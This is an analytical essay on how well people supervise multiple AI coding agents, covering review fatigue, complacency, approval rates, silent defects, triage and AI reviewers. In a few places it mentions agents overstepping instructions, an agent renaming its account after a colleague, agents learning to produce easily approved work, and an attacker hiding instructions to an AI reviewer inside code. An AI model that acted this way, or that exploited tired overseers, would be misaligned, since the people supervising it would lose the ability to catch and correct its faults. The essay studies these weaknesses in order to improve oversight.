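If the team's output stays the same, it is still better off with the new agents, but faults reach users a quarter as often rather than a tenth as often. If the team uses the new agents to produce ten times as much, reviewers miss more faults in total than before, even without time pressure. At 6 minutes a change, they would also find a fault only about every 14 hours, compared with about every 70 minutes with the old agents.

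Feedback affects how far people shift. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. Without feedback, people who sort objects into categories sometimes do the opposite and count milder cases as examples of the rare category. A code reviewer who rarely sees a serious fault might begin to treat trivial ones as serious. We can't tell from either result how large the effect is in code review, where people have to reason about what a program will do and often don't know what the fault will look like.

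### The parole judges

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions wears people out, so their later decisions are worse. If it exists, reviewing a large number of cases would make a reviewer's later decisions worse even when every case gets enough time.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) divided the judges' days into three sessions separated by two food breaks. Prisoners heard at the start of a session had about a 65% chance of a favourable ruling. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The study covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's press release *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). The usual interpretation is that tired judges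 choose the easy and safe option of leaving the prisoner where they are.

A drop from 65% to almost nothing is far larger than most effects in psychology, which is itself a reason for caution. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. Boards tended to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last. *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* also notes the argument that the effect comes from the order of cases rather than from lunch.

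Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that the size of the hungry judge effect is overestimated. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so a judge with a few minutes left before lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long. The last cases of a session will then mostly be quick refusals, even if the judge is no more tired or severe than before.

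Later research hasn't settled whether decision fatigue affects judges. Andersson and colleagues mention published studies both for and against it, and an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect. Studies in other fields report that doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in the day and that financial analysts round their forecasts more often after a series of hard decisions.

Andersson and colleagues criticise this literature because researchers usually look for a pattern first and then explain it as fatigue. Researchers who already know the result can describe more prescriptions, fewer operations or higher urgency ratings as the easy option. Andersson and colleagues therefore fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and a journal accepted the plan before they ran the main tests.

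Researchers studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who rate the urgency of callers' problems on a five-level scale. Callers reach an essentially random nurse among those on duty, so tired and fresh nurses deal with similar problems at the same time of day. The researchers compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just begun an afternoon shift, and compared calls before and after breaks. If decision fatigue exists, tired nurses should choose their own most common rating more often, or rate callers as more urgent to be safe.

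They did neither, and in every main test the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if the predicted effect existed. This is better evidence than the parole study, because the comparison was closer to random and the researchers couldn't choose their measures after seeing the results. It doesn't rule out a weaker effect or one that appears only in certain jobs.

There is somewhat better evidence for the effect of ordinary tiredness on long or late shifts. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that radiologists' errors tend to occur late in the shift, on average about nine hours in. For MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. For simpler images it was 0.13% and 0.14%, a difference too small to matter much. Supervisors have good reason to avoid reviewing late at night, but not to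 dismiss a review because it follows several others that morning.

### Which way the errors lean

Hurried or tired reviewers may approve too much or reject too much, depending on what they expect to find, which decision takes less work, and which mistake they are likely to be blamed for.

| Reviewer | The easy or safe decision | Evidence on where the errors lean |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Grant, because refusal needs written reasons | Towards granting |
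| Mammogram reader late in a session | Don't call the woman back | Fewer false alarms, with a small loss of detected cancers in Norway |
| Baggage screener, when threats are rare | Let the bag through | Towards missed threats |
| Parole judge | Keep the prisoner in jail | Towards refusal, if the effect is real |
| Advice-line nurse | Rate the problem as more urgent | No change found |

A code reviewer with a long queue has a reason to approve changes, because approving usually takes a click, while rejecting means explaining what is wrong. After a recent outage, the reviewer may be more inclined to reject changes, fearing blame for a fault more than complaints about delay. Such defensive reviewing may be another reason the firms that Chen and Stratton studied sent back more pull requests after adopting agents.

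Careless rejection is also much easier with agents. A human colleague will object if a reviewer sends back sound work with a vague comment, but an agent will just redo the task, so a reviewer can type "check this again" without having read the change. The redone work then returns to the same queue, leaving the reviewer even less time for everything else in it.

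## Do people check less as they supervise more agents?

Checking can decline even when a reviewer has plenty of time. A supervisor who has approved fifty sound changes in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next one, and may look less closely without deciding to. There is fairly good evidence that people check agents less as they get used to them. It is harder to show that adding agents makes people check each one less, and the best evidence for that comes from 1990s experiments on cockpit automation.

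### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

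In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor an automatic system while doing other tasks. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while the system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. The system occasionally missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to notice and correct. They overlooked most of these missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but caught far more when it kept changing. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the missed faults.

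When people neglect steering, it visibly goes wrong, but a gauge they neglect usually looks fine. Similarly, an agent with a question stops and appears at the top of a list, but nothing happens when a supervisor doesn't check an agent that is working quietly. Each extra agent adds visible demands, which leaves less attention for checks that nobody asks for.

Experience may not help much. According to a summary of their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice or training did not eliminate it. Like Mackworth's clock experiment, though, these studies apply better to watching live sessions than to reviewing finished changes.

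### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of automation*. Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person no longer does the routine work that kept them in practice and aware of the system's state. When the machine fails, typically in an unusual and difficult situation, they are less prepared to deal with it than they would have been without the machine.

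A presentation published by NASA similarly concludes from later research that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, because people lose track of what the system is doing. An operator who rarely has to intervene can therefore look very productive but struggle when the automation fails.

Bainbridge argues that supervisors need the skills the machine has taken over, and that supervising doesn't maintain those skills. Evidence on AI agents supports the first claim much better than the second.

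### Ninety-three per cent approved

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts. That rate doesn't show whether users approve without checking, because we don't know how many requests they should have refused. A user who refuses the worst 7% of requests has the same acceptance rate as one who refuses 7% at random. Harmful requests also seem to be rare. For one test, Anthropic assembled only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and explained that each had to come from a real session in which the agent attempted something dangerous.

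In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, participants said they had become less careful with experience. They approved prompts they recognised without much thought, and sometimes didn't check at all when time was short. Refusing also takes more effort than approving, because a refused agent looks for another way to do the task and may soon ask for permission to do something else.

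Many approval prompts give users little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the action would do to the files (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the file contains.

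Users who had turned the prompts off often did so to avoid answering hundreds per session. At 10 seconds each, 300 prompts take 50 minutes, so approving actions in three such sessions would take a supervisor two and a half hours. Turning prompts off may be the only practical way to run several agents that prompt this often. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how often turning them off leads to harm.

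*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed agents' pull requests over time and found a similar drift. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points, 65% came to approve more and 35% less. Approval rose by 9.1 points among 241 reviewers of work by GitHub's Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of work by Devin, another coding agent. Better code could also raise approval rates, but the effort reviewers put into their comments was more consistent with habituation than with well-founded trust.

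### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded, however, that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

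The increase could occur without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Suppose that all sessions have the same number of turns and that everyone, regardless of experience, interrupts 21% of turns in sessions without approvals and 1% in sessions with them. People then interrupt 5% of turns if 20% of sessions run without approvals, and 9% if 40% do. The 21% and 1% rates are invented, but they show that a larger share of sessions without approvals could explain the whole increase.

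Many interruptions aren't corrections. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that its default setting at the time pushed new users towards approving every action.

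Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People should need to intervene less if agents make fewer mistakes, so this is some of the best evidence that a decline in supervision can be sensible. However, Anthropic used Claude itself to judge which sessions had succeeded.

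### The shortcuts developers take

Few developers seem to watch their agents closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely followed the agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly skimmed its log. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long.

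They therefore put much of their effort into preparation. They divided work into small pieces they could test separately, partly to have less to check later. This is also oversight, although a count of approvals or interruptions would not include it.

When they reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts. The right-hand column shows the kind of fault each shortcut would miss.

| What developers relied on | What it would miss |
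|---|---|
| The agent's plan, as a guide to what it had done | A departure from the plan |
| Passing tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
| A quick look at the files, summaries or explanations | A fault in the details |
| The agent's judgement, in unfamiliar areas | A mistake the developer can't recognise |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers also took fewer shortcuts when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

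Reading every line isn't always enough, though. A third developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Such a review takes as long as a proper one, but the reviewer may be unable to recognise a mistake. More information doesn't necessarily help either. In three studies of an agent that operates a computer, people missed small but consequential errors when they saw a long list of the agent's steps (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*).

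Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 gave their agents small tasks. Their habits may be less suitable for agents that work for hours, because an early mistake has more time to spread.

### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment on how people rely on passing tests. In it, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, a fault that passed the checks, in the other two. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

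One task was to total a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
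|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to this particular task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Nearly everyone checked something, so a lack of checking wasn't the main failure. In 23 tasks, people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five, their own test exposed the defect, but they didn't realise what the result meant.

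They also didn't know that their checks had failed. After missing a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were better at judging their own effort, and on average said they had been more thorough in tasks where they caught the defect than in tasks where they missed it.

Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes went to the repair itself, but finding defects evidently took time too, and a supervisor with several agents waiting is under pressure to save that time.

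Visible failures may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, one task with correct code is enough to remove most of the extra care that follows a visible failure.

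The results depend heavily on the defects the researchers chose. The share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The participants were mostly intermediate programmers working on code that nobody would use, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes. Professionals would probably do better on their own projects, but they would have much more code to check.

Every participant had one agent and no competing work. People can therefore miss most silent defects without supervising several agents at all.

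### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that supervising agents demands more attention than people have, so people fall back on quick judgements. In their account, people also lose the skills needed to judge the work because they do less of it themselves, which makes them still less able to intervene. If companies then train agents on people's approvals, the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

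There is strong evidence that agents produce more than people can follow. Engineers at Anthropic could not read most of their agents' output even if they did nothing else. The interviews and the experiment also support the claim that people rely on quick judgements, although people in the experiment did so without being overloaded.

The claim that supervisors lose their skills has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in other fields, developers' own reports, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. None of this shows that people who supervise coding agents become worse at finding faults. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but this is only a self-report.

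In the 36-person experiment, people who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent users of agents did no better or worse than the others, which is some evidence that using agents doesn't quickly erode programming skill. It doesn't rule out a gradual loss, because the sample was small and people who use agents a lot may have started out as better programmers. The results also suggest that practice with agents is no substitute for knowing how to program.

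The same people also improved during the session. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first solutions were wrong. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. So people can get better at supervising if they soon learn what they missed. Most supervisors don't get such feedback, because a fault in real code may appear months later, be found by someone else, or never appear at all.

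The last step, in which training on careless approvals makes agents harder to supervise, is hypothetical. People tend to prefer AI systems that agree with them, so a company that trained on approval alone would have reason to worry. But Mitchell and colleagues don't cite a case in which tired supervisors' approvals changed how an agent behaved.

They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time. This reply is only partly convincing, because people in the experiment adapted within a single session once they had seen their mistakes. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, but they reply that people need the same fading skills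 to judge an explanation. A third is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. They reply that such agents don't exist yet and that safety rules already require oversight.

### When more review lets more through

If reviewers get worse as they review more, asking them to check everything could be less safe than asking them to check some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked through this idea with a simple model. Software gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person. A perfectly reliable person should see every action. Turan instead assumes that the reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, falls with the number of reviews already done:

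reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with C = 25 stops every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls to 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions chosen to be hard to judge. Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
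|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones. Sending 64% of actions lets through about 35. The software wrongly allows some dangerous actions that the reviewer never sees, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the rest.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and no human reviewed anything in the study, so the result shows only what would happen if people tired in this way. Turan acknowledges this and describes the model as a reason to run a study with people. The labels are also debatable. Three AI systems playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately with each other, and their majority view matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

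Turan also assumes a much steeper decline than the best evidence on expert reviewers suggests. The reviewer in Turan's model misses four dangers in five after 65 cases and never recovers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no clear fall in the share of cancers that experts detected over 200 mammograms without a break. If reliability fell slowly enough, it would be safest to send everything to the person. Reliability may fall faster with permission prompts, since clicking through them takes much less thought than reading a mammogram, but nobody has measured this.

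The model does show how agents can affect one another, because a reviewer's load is the total of all their requests. If each agent sends ten requests an hour, one agent uses up a capacity of 25 requests in two and a half hours, and five agents use it up in half an hour. A harmless request from one agent therefore makes the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous request from another.

### Sensible trust or neglect?

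Less checking is a mistake only if the checks were worth making. In a simple calculation, a check is worth its time if:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the work contains a serious fault, d is the chance that the check finds the fault, L is the time lost if it gets through, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds 40% of faults, and each missed fault wastes 8 hours. If one change in ten is faulty, the check saves 19 minutes on average, more than the 10 it takes. If better agents reduce the rate to one in fifty, the check saves less than 4 minutes, and a sensible supervisor would skip it. But if a missed fault would waste 80 hours, the check saves 38 minutes even at the lower rate.

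Adding agents can make checking less worthwhile even if the agents make no more mistakes. Ten minutes of checking may keep other agents waiting, so the total loss could be 20 minutes of work instead of 10. The check that saved 19 minutes is then no longer worthwhile. A supervisor can therefore have good reason to check each agent less as the number of agents grows, even though more faults get through. This is especially risky if the faults harm customers or colleagues, because the supervisor may not take that harm into account.

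Some of the evidence is consistent with people trusting agents sensibly. Developers check important code more closely than prototypes, and Anthropic found that its engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than their own. But people in the experiment were confident when they shouldn't have been, and someone who can't tell whether a check has worked can't easily judge how much checking is enough.

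On Anthropic's public interface, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. If complex tasks are more likely to go wrong, the calculation implies that people should be more involved in them. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. These reasons explain the lower involvement but don't show that it is safe.

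Supervisors who step in only when something looks wrong also need a visible sign of the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, but its symptom appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. An attentive supervisor could therefore have caught many of these errors early, but one who waited for an obvious problem would usually have stepped in near the end.

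Better data could separate trust from neglect:

| What to measure | Sensible trust | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate, from an independent recheck of a random sample | Falls along with checking | Stays the same while checking falls |
| Time spent on risky changes | Holds up better than time on trivial ones | Falls just as much |
| Serious faults planted in the agents' work | Supervisors still catch most of them | Supervisors catch fewer over time |
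| Response when an agent becomes less reliable | More checking | Little change |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several similar measures, including planted errors and whether review time increases with the complexity of the work. They warn that these are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of checking well. For example, a supervisor who knows the company counts review minutes can leave a window open without reviewing the work in it.

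Counting clicks would be an even worse way to measure attention. Participants who fixed silent defects spent an average of 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed them. Treating typing as a sign of engagement would therefore make the more successful reviewers look less attentive.

### Varying the number of agents

None of these studies of AI agents compares people who supervise different numbers of them. Anthropic's figures track users as they gain experience, and the other studies either look at one agent at a time or don't report how many each person was running. No published experiment appears to assign people one, three or six AI agents and measure how many faults they catch. The robot experiments did vary the number of machines, but they measured waiting and completed tasks, not the quality of review.

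Company logs could help because they may record how many sessions a person had open during each review. But people probably open more sessions when their tasks are easy, so shorter reviews on busy days would not prove that they were checking less carefully. An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning the number of agents at random and planting the same faults in each condition. It would have to be fairly large. If supervisors with one agent catch 40% of faults and those with six catch 30%, researchers would need about 350 faulty changes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 in total.

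## What lets one person supervise more agents without checking less?

Simple arithmetic shows where a supervisor's hour goes. The time that n agents take up is:

minutes per hour = n × (q × a + f × s × r)

Here q is the number of questions and approval prompts each agent sends per hour, and a is the number of minutes a person takes to answer one. Each agent finishes f changes per hour, a person reviews a share s of them, and each review takes r minutes.

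Suppose each agent asks three questions an hour that take 2 minutes each to answer, and finishes one change an hour that takes 14 minutes to review. Each agent then needs 20 minutes of the supervisor's time per hour, so one person can supervise three agents. Halving the number of questions would raise that to an average of 3.5 agents, and halving the review time instead would raise it to 4.6.

Reviewing only half of the changes also lets one person supervise 4.6 agents, and so does slowing the agents down until they finish half as many changes. But the three methods have very different results. Presenting a change more clearly can shorten its review with no loss, while skipping half of the changes lets through any faults they contain. Slower agents let the supervisor check everything, but 4.6 of them deliver less work than three did at full speed. Remedies should therefore be judged by their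 effect on faults and output, rather than by the number of agents they allow.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Planning tool and dashboard | Time per agent | Trial with 16 developers, without code review |
| Triage by risk | Share of work reviewed | Tests on agents' answers, with an assumed human reviewer |
| Random sampling | Share of work reviewed | Probability theory |
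| Automated tests and AI reviewers | Share of work reviewed, and faults that reach a person | Tests on work with known faults |
| Specifications and automatic rules | Time per review | Practitioners' reports |
| Agents that manage agents | Number of requests | Tests on teams of agents, without a human supervisor |
| Limits on unfinished work | Arrival rate | Proposals for agents, practice in air traffic control |
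| Planted errors | Nothing directly, but they measure whether reviewers still notice faults | Experiments, but no trial as a routine for supervisors |

### Keeping track of the agents

ParallelPilot, the tool that Long and colleagues built after their interviews, runs alongside a developer's coding agents. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file. A log summarises each session, and a dashboard marks sessions that have finished or need an answer.

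The 16 developers in the trial worked on a dating app and a shopping app, with six tickets each. They had 20 minutes for each app, using the tool for one and an ordinary coding assistant for the other.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 (63% more) |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
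| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finish or need help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The gains in speed and the number of agents were statistically significant, but the differences in the last two rows were not. Six of the eight developers who used the tool first kept using its methods on the other project, for example by asking which tasks would touch the same file. Part of the benefit may therefore come from planning habits that don't require the tool.

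The tool made it easier to see which agent needed attention, but not to judge what that agent had done. Four developers found the agents' output easier to verify with the tool, three found it easier without, and nine found no difference. One noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" and asked fewer follow-up questions. Others said that tracking the agents by hand had helped them remember what each one was doing.

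The short tasks did not test the most important part of supervision, because nobody had to review or merge code. The researchers confirmed that each completed ticket matched a real change in the code, which is a much weaker test than a review. At 14 minutes per review, the tickets completed in a 20-minute session would take about 80 minutes to review if the developer had used the tool and 59 if not, so the tool may lengthen the review queue. Twenty minutes is also too short for a developer to forget what a session was about or for an early mistake to surface hours later.

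### Sending people the risky cases

Triage reduces the share of work that people review. It is safe only if the work they skip contains few serious faults.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested triage on a medical task. An agent searches a patient's record to answer an audit question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. Answers below a chosen level of confidence go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

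reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The researchers set a threshold for each of 16 agent systems on 375 cases and tested it on 375 others. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But showing that the agent and human reviewers together were at least 76% reliable required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

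Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. With the researchers' 5-point safety margin, reviewing answers at random would have meant checking nearly half of them for either system. A team that wants to save review time therefore has reason to measure how well an agent's confidence predicts its errors, as well as how often it is right.

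Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed anything in this test. That figure may be optimistic for people with a long queue. Sonnet 5's threshold would still have passed with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would have passed only with reviewers who were right at least 81% of the time.

The large savings from triage also depended on a target that allowed almost a quarter of the answers to be wrong. With a target of 85% reliability, people had to review more than 90% of each system's answers.

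Confidence doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do, so triage also has to take into account whether someone could undo the mistake. A change on a separate branch can wait for review, but nobody can take back an email sent to a customer. Wang and colleagues suggest holding back outside effects such as emails, where possible, until someone has checked them. A supervisor could then approve several at once instead of answering a prompt for each.

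Backups can fix fewer failures than they seem to. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague for information and instead renamed its own account after that colleague. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

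*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for software, in which automatic monitors inspect everything and people see only selected cases. It presents the benefit as a design claim and does not measure reviewers' time, the depth of their reviews or the faults that go undetected. Turan's model of a reviewer who tires also favours selective review, but that result depends on an assumed rate of fatigue.

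### Checking a random sample

Triage works only where someone can tell which cases are risky. A random sample can also reveal faults that nobody expected.

Suppose 5% of a large stream of changes is defective and a reviewer checks 20 at random. If the reviewer recognises every defect they see, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If the stream contains 1,000 changes, 50 are defective. On average the reviewer finds one of them, and the other 49 go through. Sampling can therefore be used to estimate how good the agents' work is, but it catches very few of the faults.

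The probability that 20 checks find at least one defect falls to 0.33 if reviewers recognise only 39% of the defects they look at, as developers did with the silent defects in the 36-person experiment. A clean sample also doesn't rule out a high defect rate. Even if 14% of the changes were defective, a perfect reviewer would find nothing in 20 checks about one time in 20.

When a team checks a random sample of changes, the number it needs to check hardly depends on how many the agents deliver. If 5% of changes are defective and the checks never miss a defect, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the agents delivered 1,000 changes or 100,000. A team that runs twice as many agents can therefore learn how reliable the agents are without checking twice as many changes.

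The team also has to decide what to do when it finds a defect. If it holds back the whole batch of 1,000 changes and spends 14 minutes reviewing each one, it needs 233 hours. It makes more sense to sample the changes that triage let through and, if the sample turns up serious faults, to send more kinds of change to human review. The team then learns what its triage misses, although faults already released remain until someone finds them.

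### What tests and AI reviewers catch

Automated tests can check every change without taking a person's time, but they catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, looked at 14,446 patches, written by 39 coding agents, that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real programming issues. A stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of them.

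Shen and colleagues then asked three AI models to review 90 patches that had passed the original tests, 55 of them wrong and 35 correct. The models could read the code, run it and write their own tests. The table shows how many of the wrong patches each model accepted at low and high effort settings.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
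| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

An AI reviewer is well worth having, since reviews by the most expensive model cost about 9 cents each and the reviewers rejected only 9% of correct patches across all settings. If 18.6% of incoming patches are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 45% of those and rejects 9% of the correct ones, about 10% of the patches it approves will be wrong. A supervisor who stopped reviewing patches the AI had approved would accept all of those wrong patches.

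These figures may understate how well the AI reviewers did, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

A team could add a second AI reviewer, but its value depends on what it catches among the faults the first one missed. Wang and colleagues express this as:

faults missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those also missed by the second

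If two reviewers each miss 45% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, about 20% of faults get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 90% of what the first one missed, about 40% get past both, only slightly fewer than with one reviewer.

AI reviewers miss many of the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), AI models reviewed 30 pieces of code and technical writing, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them. One review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%, so both models still missed more than 40%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from using a better second reviewer rather than a different one.

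Song also cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so a second model may be a less independent check as models improve.

A reviewer that is allowed to rewrite the work can also make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tried every combination of two models as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. Reviews improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but no reviewer improved on Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The harmful reviews replaced working drafts with ones that failed.

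Giving the reviewer different evidence probably matters more than choosing a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that a reviewer helps most when it reads something the author did not use. If the author misread the request, a reviewer that reads only the author's summary will probably approve the mistake, but one that starts from the original request might notice it.

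*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes much further, arguing that agents can replace human inspection. To prevent wrong approvals, it proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes in. But it concedes that models from the same family may miss the faults they tend to produce, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. Song's results suggest that agreement among similar models would be weak protection. AI review can justify less human checking of easily reversed changes, but it is a poor reason to skip human review of changes that could do serious harm.

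### Combining several layers

Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* and found that the practitioners' teams spread supervision over three layers. Specifications and instruction files guide the agent before it writes anything. Automatic checks reject code that breaks a rule. People then concentrate on questions that are hard to put into rules, such as whether a design suits the rest of the system and will still be easy to maintain years later.

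The layers save some effort but also shift some of it to other tasks. One software architect said that reviewing a piece of AI-written code by hand took three to four times as long as generating it, and that two-thirds of the team's time went into refining specifications. Spending time on a specification lets one person supervise more agents only if it saves even more time on answering questions and reviewing work.

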